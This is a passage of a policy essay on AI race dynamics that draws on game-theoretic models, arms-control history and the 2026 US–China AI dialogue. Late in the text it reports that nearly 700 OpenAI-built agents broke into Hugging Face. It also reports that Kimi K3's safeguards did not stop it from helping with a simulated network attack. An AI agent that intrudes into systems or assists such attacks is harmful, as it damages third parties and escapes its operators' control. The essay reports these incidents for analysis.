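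The same incentives can discourage arms control talks. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow may hide their interest in a deal because they fear a rival will demand political concessions for it. He also thinks that today's leaders, unlike those after the Cuban Missile Crisis, have not felt enough harm from failing to agree.

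Rivals that were completely honest with each other would still face the commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will later gain by breaking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other.

Suppose States A and B divide an income of 100 a year. They are evenly matched, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income and give the winner the rest. Each can expect 40 a year from fighting, so both would prefer a 50–50 split. But if A's chance of winning is going to rise to 90 per cent next year, A will then be able to demand 72, leaving B with 28. A can promise now to leave B 45, but nothing will make it keep that promise. If B cares enough about later years, it does better to fight now.

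The bargain could survive a smaller shift. If A's chance rose only to 60 per cent, it could demand 48, and B would keep 52. On these figures, the bargain fails once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first gives a large advantage, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. The mechanism can also arise when states bargain over a source of power. For example, surrendering strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights makes the next demand harder to resist.

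*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war when one state is close to building it. Powell's condition suggests a limit to this argument. In the example above, if war would destroy more than a third of the income, B would do better to wait even if A were about to become certain of victory. Nuclear war could easily be that destructive. However, sabotage would do much less damage, and leaders who expected a victorious rival to destroy their country would have less reason to wait.

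### What rivals know about each other

Arms race models usually treat war or wasted money as the danger, but with some new technologies the builder might cause a disaster by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

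A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A safe win by somebody else is worth 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that skill matters more, compared with cutting corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
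| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, so the race is most dangerous when both are weak. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity. If it were any safer, the second team could gain by cutting corners to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 gives none.

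In this model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding "decisiveness", a measure of how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives about a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and 99 per cent at 50. Greater decisiveness usually increases the risk of disaster, because a little corner-cutting gives a larger advantage.

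Public information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals may compete less hard if they learn that they are far apart, or more recklessly if they learn that they are close. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. In both models, the race is no more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows only its own, but a government could hardly choose not to know its own capability.

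Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40, but the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. Their example of public information about a close race is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite programme. The first American satellite followed four months later.

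These cases are consistent with the model but do not test it well. Building too many missiles is different from making an experimental technology less safe, and domestic politics could also explain the American response. The models concern information about who is ahead, whereas an inspection could show whether both sides are keeping an agreement without revealing how close either is to a breakthrough.

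### When a pause on superintelligence would be in each side's interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether states could have selfish reasons to accept such a moratorium. The paper, from May 2026, has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the institute.

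In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and a pause carries none. Four variables determine the result:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, starting from 0 when they are level.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
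- The cost of losing control measures how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- Uncertainty determines how far luck can overcome a difference in capability or speed.

The following payoffs come from the model's formulas for evenly matched states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1.

| Result for the state | Cost of losing control = 1 | Cost = 2 | Cost = 10 |
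|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Above about 1.6, neither state gains by abandoning a joint pause, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At a cost of 2, for example, each state prefers a joint pause but needs to be about 79 per cent sure that the other will pause before it does so itself. From about 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

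A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With a capability gap of 0.1, the frontrunner will keep to a joint pause once the cost reaches about 0.4, but the laggard will do so only once it reaches 2.8. With a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

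A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. For evenly matched states, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 has almost the same effect. Somebody always wins in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, so this variable works more like luck in the race than uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how they describe it. It is the reverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

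The result depends heavily on how the model defines racing and pausing. A "pause" means development with maximum safety, and one of the pausing states still ends up with superintelligence. A ban would leave both without it, so the model does not directly show that a ban would be stable. The threshold also depends on the assumed risks, which are 15 per cent for racing and zero for a pause. If a pause carried a 5 per cent risk, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and a pause still carried none, the threshold would be about 2.9.

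Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. These surveys show serious concern but do not measure the actual risk. The model also assumes a single decision by two unified governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. A government that put the harm at 1 would race even if its rival put it at 5.

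The paper argues that a loss of control is increasingly seen as bad, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but much weaker evidence that either government considers a loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules, which suggests the opposite.

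### The case for the leader to race

Opponents of a moratorium argue that a country that stops will lose to one that continues. Roussel and colleagues attribute this view to *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It also noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

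This is a strong argument against pausing alone when the cost of losing control is low. When that cost is 1 in the table, a state facing a racing rival gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. The argument applies to a joint pause, which gives each state 0.50, only if the states cannot trust or check each other.

A more ambitious argument is that a leader should race now to be careful later. The model by Armstrong and colleagues offers some support, since a leader with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, similarly suggests that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

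But the leader must gain a lead before it can use it, and its rival will probably keep advancing too. According to earlier research summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap can increase the danger when hostility is high. Fear of falling behind can also persist when the facts no longer justify it. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Pulling ahead quickly might also create the sudden shift in power that, in Powell's analysis, gives the weaker side a reason to attack first.

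The leader could instead compensate the laggard for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain more by continuing the exchange than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact's ability to prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

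## How the number of holders changes the problem

Most of the rivalries modelled so far have two players. With more holders, a disaster can start in more places, and each holder has less reason to think its own restraint will make a difference. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while the number of people who can run a capable AI model grows whenever a developer publishes one for anyone to download.

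### Adding up the risk

Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. With two holders, the chance of a safe year is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 per cent. For n holders, each with a yearly risk of p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 per cent each, it is about 10 per cent for ten holders and 63 per cent for a hundred. Risk accumulates over years in the same way, so ten holders also reach 63 per cent after ten years.

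To keep the total risk at 1 per cent a year, ten holders would each need to cut their own risk to about 0.1 per cent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead tries to stop the number of holders from growing.

Who holds a technology can matter more than how many hold it. If nine holders each have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and the tenth has a risk of 5 per cent, the total is 5.9 per cent. Removing one of the careful holders would cut the total only to 5.8 per cent, while making the careless one as safe as the rest would cut it to 1 per cent.

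The formula overstates the chance of disaster if the same events would cause every holder's disaster. If ten holders all failed in the same years, the yearly risk would stay at 1 per cent. This could partly apply to AI, because thousands of users may run copies of one model that share a flaw, though a disaster would then happen everywhere at once.

The formula understates the danger if holders make one another less safe. If competition among ten holders raised each one's yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the total would be 18 per cent instead of 10. The danger may also come from crises between pairs of holders. Ten holders form 45 pairs, so at a risk of 1 per cent a year for each pair, the total would be 36 per cent. In reality, the risk varies greatly from pair to pair. Britain and France are much less likely to fight each other than India and Pakistan are.

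### The unilateralist's curse

A holder can also do harm while trying to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take some action alone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group will act too often, because the action happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

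One of their examples is a country that cools the planet by releasing sulphate particles after the other countries able to do so have decided against it. Suppose five governments have this ability, and the true value of a release is −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each government estimates the value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A government will wrongly favour the release if its error is above +1, and the chance of this is 16 per cent. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84^5, or 42 per cent, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty governments, that chance rises to 97 per cent.

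None of these governments is selfish, biased or part of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. The result depends on their errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty climate model, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be closer to 16 per cent.

The hydrogen bomb may be a real case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more confident in judging Thomas Austin's decision to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and one person doing so was enough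 to start a plague.

One remedy is for group members to share their evidence before anyone acts. This may not settle the disagreement, and it is impossible if they don't know who the others are. When the dispute is about whether to release dangerous information, sharing evidence can also spread that information.

Members who cannot talk to each other can instead require a larger expected benefit before acting, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winner has overestimated the prize. If the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. With four actors and a true value of −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken action from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. However, an action with a true value of +1, which somebody would almost certainly have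 taken without the higher threshold, fails to happen 6 per cent of the time.

The group can also leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. In the example with five governments, a majority would wrongly approve the release only 3 per cent of the time. Microbiologists took a related approach in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines.

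Deferring to the majority can block a good action when the lone dissenter is right. Suppose an action is worth +1, but a shared prejudice lowers everyone's estimate by 2. There is a 58 per cent chance that at least one member, acting alone, would see that the action is worthwhile, but only a 3 per cent chance that a majority would approve it. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them.

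The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on cases like this, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that greater conformity might not have improved history. They suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical objection is strong for newspapers and ordinary science, where others can usually correct a mistake, but much weaker for irreversible actions, because one bad result could outweigh many good ones.

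Voting also raises the question of who should vote. If only the holders of a technology can vote, those who could have built it but decided not to are left out, which biases the result towards enthusiasts. A holder might also vote while intending to ignore the result if it loses.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member can block something useful. If a treaty has a true value of +1 to everyone and all five states must ratify it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one mistakenly refuses. Requiring unanimous consent therefore protects against a rash agreement but raises the risk that the states reach no agreement at all.

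### Whose effort matters

Having many parties is a bigger obstacle for some problems than for others. Global public goods benefit every country, and no country can be excluded from them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies these goods by whose effort determines the result.

| What determines the result | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Each capable state may wait for another to pay |
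| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | One failure can undo the work of the rest |
| The combined effort | Limiting climate change | Each state gains by leaving the work to others |
| Mutual restraint | Ending nuclear tests | Each holder may gain by making an exception for itself |

Suppose three states put efforts of 9, 5 and 1 into a common problem. If only the largest effort counts, the result is 9, and the state contributing 1 makes no difference. If the efforts add up, the result is 15. If only the smallest effort counts, the result is 1, and the other states would do better to help the weakest state than to increase their own efforts.

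Smallpox eradication needed success in every country where the disease still spread, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Once the disease was gone, countries could stop vaccinating, and none had much to gain by bringing it back. Limiting climate change doesn't require every country to take part. According to a review of *Why Cooperate?*, countries as small as Monaco and Montenegro can stay out without defeating the effort.

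Restraint over nuclear testing never reaches a similar end point, because a holder can resume testing whenever it sees an advantage. Partial restraint is still useful, however. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 damaged the norm against testing but did not cancel the benefit of the other nuclear powers holding back.

AI training also calls for mutual restraint, but the value of partial restraint depends on the danger. If a single uncontrollable system could harm everyone, the result depends on the least careful developer, as smallpox eradication depended on the least successful country. If the harm comes from many ordinary acts of misuse, halving the number of dangerous models would still help. Some safety research resembles asteroid defence because one laboratory could discover a technique that all the others can copy, though they would still have to use it.

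### Free-riding and the Montreal Protocol

Free-riding means enjoying the benefits of a common effort without contributing to it. Suppose ten states can each contribute 1 unit of resources to reduce a danger, and each contribution gives every state a benefit worth 0.3 units. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 units in benefits, for a net gain of 2. But a state that drops out still gains 2.7 units from the other nine contributions.

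When one of two rivals cheats, the other can respond by ending its own restraint, which punishes only the cheat. But when one of ten states cheats, the other nine would lose heavily if they all stopped contributing in order to punish it. They may prefer to tolerate the cheating, and each state can foresee this.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed these incentives by barring its members from trading ozone-damaging chemicals, and certain products containing them, with non-members. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both suppliers and customers.

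In the example, suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner reduces a state's gain by 0.2. When all ten belong, each still gains 2. A state that left would receive 2.7 in benefits but lose 1.8 in trade, for a net gain of 0.9. A state does better by joining once seven of the other nine have joined. With only six, it does slightly better by staying out, and a state that joined alone would be much worse off.

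This kind of treaty needs a way to reach the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It gave developing countries extra time, and a fund created in 1990 helped them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Trade restrictions don't fully explain this, because industry was also developing affordable substitutes.

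Chips could provide similar leverage over AI. The most advanced ones depend on a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which supplies essential machinery. Governments could allow sales only to countries that accepted inspections of their data centres and limits on training.

Under the American export controls that Baker and colleagues described in 2025, a country that limits its own AI training has no general assurance that it can then buy freely. Such controls may slow a rival without giving it any reason to show restraint.

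The threat of losing access also weakens if a country can make its own chips. In the example, if losing each trading partner lowered a state's payoff by only 0.05 instead of 0.2, the state would get 2.25 by leaving a treaty with nine other members and 2 by staying. China has an obvious reason to develop its own supply, and tighter controls strengthen that reason. Advanced AI also has no close substitute, whereas many ozone-damaging chemicals did. Access to chips could make an agreement more attractive to countries without their own chip industry, but it probably could not bring China in by itself.

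### How quickly followers reach the AI frontier

Open-weight models are AI models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the models' safeguards and that developers cannot withdraw copies already in circulation. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long a capability stays with a few companies.

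The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Epoch counts a model as having caught up if the older leader is not significantly better, which shortens the measured lag. If the follower's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, used a different index. On 3 December 2026, it put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

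These figures may make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and leading companies may have better, unreleased models. The analysis *How far behind are open models* concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used some tests that developers could not have seen and put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models. CAISI also says that the American lead is growing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the lead has stayed roughly constant.

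AISI measured a lag in hacking skills of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months in October. The gap was wider on the hardest work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes British and American tests in which leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 software exploitation tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

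Followers' models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of its network attack test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Export controls can slow followers by limiting their compute, but the lag figures do not show how much of the gap the controls cause. Followers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot learned partly from Anthropic's Claude this way, though he considers it only part of the explanation. He also notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, so the controls have evidently not prevented Chinese companies from building very large models.

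### An agreement among only a few

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of today's fastest followers as well as the leaders. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Amazon is American. Epoch AI's data also include developers in France and the United Arab Emirates, which the agreement would not cover.

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training could not recall models that are already public. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If the governments limited training but let companies publish the resulting models, people in every other country could still use them. To keep a dangerous capability among a few holders, the agreement would have to restrict publication before the first open-weight model with that capability appeared.

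The lag figures are a poor guide to how fast outsiders would advance after the leaders stopped. Followers now use the leaders' published methods and can distil their models, and a pause would cut off the supply of new methods and models. If an outsider were eight months behind and could advance only half as fast as the leaders did, it would need 16 months to reach the point where they stopped. The members would then have to decide whether to let it pass them.

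Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar problem for an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is expected to take 12. If the signatories discovered the project only when construction began, they might have less than a year to persuade the country to join or to cut off its supplies.

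## Restraint without a treaty

Negotiating a treaty can easily take longer than the year or less that the signatories in Finke's example might have to respond. The talks that produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Rivals can still restrain themselves while they negotiate, or when they see no prospect of a treaty. How much this helps depends on what drives the rivalry:

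- Misunderstanding: one side misreads what the other has done or plans to do.
- Fear: a side would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, as in a stag hunt.
- Temptation: a side gains by arming even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Measure | Mainly reduces | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit limits | Misunderstanding about where to stop | Temptation, if the rival cannot retaliate |
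| Taboos on use | Temptation to use a weapon | Temptation to build and keep it |
| Reciprocal unilateral steps | Fear | Temptation to cheat in secret |
| Hotlines and notification rules | Misunderstanding | Temptation, and fear of a rival's real plans |

### Tacit limits and taboos

To observe a tacit limit, rivals must pick the same stopping point without an explicit agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It stands out, so each person can expect the other to choose it.

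A complete ban on poison gas is a focal point because anyone can tell when an army has broken it. If the rule allowed gas only in defence, the two sides would argue about whether each use was defensive. Armies also needed a reason to obey the ban, and the fear of retaliation gave them one. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and never used them against each other in battle. Japan did use gas against China, which could not reply in kind.

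A taboo adds a moral reason for restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as wrong to use, even against enemies without them, such as North Vietnam. Fear of the Soviet Union and China could also explain some of this restraint. The taboo did not stop states from building tens of thousands more weapons. A taboo on use would also come too late for a technology that could cause a disaster during development.

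### When one side moves first

A state can take a limited step toward restraint by itself and invite its rival to match it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a series of such steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). They work by giving each side evidence about the other's intentions, and the evidence is better when matching the step requires giving something up.

Suppose State A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State B wants only security. A security-seeking B would match a step by A 90 per cent of the time, while an expansionist B would match it only 30 per cent of the time because of the sacrifice involved. If B matches the step, A's confidence that B wants only security rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75 per cent, which exceeds the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier stag hunt. If the step required so little sacrifice that an expansionist B would match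 it 80 per cent of the time, a match would raise A's confidence to only 53 per cent.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence, and in 1970 he extended the policy to toxins. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and thought the nuclear arsenal already deterred attack. The United States also had little to gain from showing poorer countries that biological weapons were useful.

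The American military destroyed its stocks within a few years, although a Senate committee learned in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Nixon's decision could not reassure Soviet officials who suspected that the American programme had continued in secret, and it did nothing to reduce the temptation to gain a monopoly on the weapons.

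The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 drew a much better response. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. Speed mattered because both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of Soviet warheads as the country broke apart.

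The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons, and most of those cuts have lasted. But the pledges included no inspections and no agreed count of each side's starting stockpile. American officials later accused Russia of leaving some of its promised cuts unfinished, which Russia denied, and neither could prove its case. Outside analysts still estimate that Russia has well over a thousand short-range warheads, and in 2023 Russia said it had moved some to Belarus.

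### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

Confidence-building measures make a rival's conduct easier to understand or predict without limiting its forces. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle courier.

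The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963 as a teleprinter link, because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated than a telephone call. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft approaching the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was intervening in the war.

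The hotline outlasted the Soviet Union, but leaders could still lie over it. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Carter publicly called the reply false.

At sea, the danger came from American and Soviet crews harassing each other. An American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and give warning signals, and it banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement was binding, but it did not limit the size of either fleet.

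In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union with reducing serious incidents, and the two navies kept talking after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement worked because neither navy wanted an accidental collision. In 1988, however, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to dispute their right to be there.

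The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998, but it has been easier to interrupt. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. The 20-month gap came during a period of high tension, when the meetings might have been most useful. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported another round in November 2026 and separate military talks on crisis communication in Washington.

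### The US–China dialogue on AI

In May 2026, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal AI dialogue with the US (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc noted that the proposal left out export controls on chips (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue, held as part of wider trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

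After President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave China's list.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
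| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The different names probably matter little for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. They could matter later if one government claimed that an ordinary system was not covered by the channel. The texts agree on substance, and neither commits either country to limit its AI development. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

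Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and warned against "illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should be involved in military uses of AI. The scope is uncertain because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule covering any decision could apply to a drone choosing a single target, while a rule covering major actions might apply only to launching a large attack. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers even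 an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention a military rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Human control over force could become a useful focal point, but only if both governments can recognise violations.

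Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, said the two sides had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. That article appeared before the meeting, so it shows only that a November round was planned.

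### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement did not settle which incidents should trigger a message or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

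Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds differ because an agent could enter many systems without damaging any of them. Triolo also proposed dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes, and said both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home.

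A 2026 incident shows why domestic reporting matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might have spent that week deciding whether the US government had ordered the attack, and the US government would have had no information to give it.

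Even a well-staffed channel would address only misunderstanding. A government might also withhold details that could help its rival exploit the same flaw. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including remote access through overseas data centres. China objected, but both governments continued the AI talks. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the channel will survive, but it also shows that the dialogue has had little effect on the competition.

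### Voluntary pacing by AI companies

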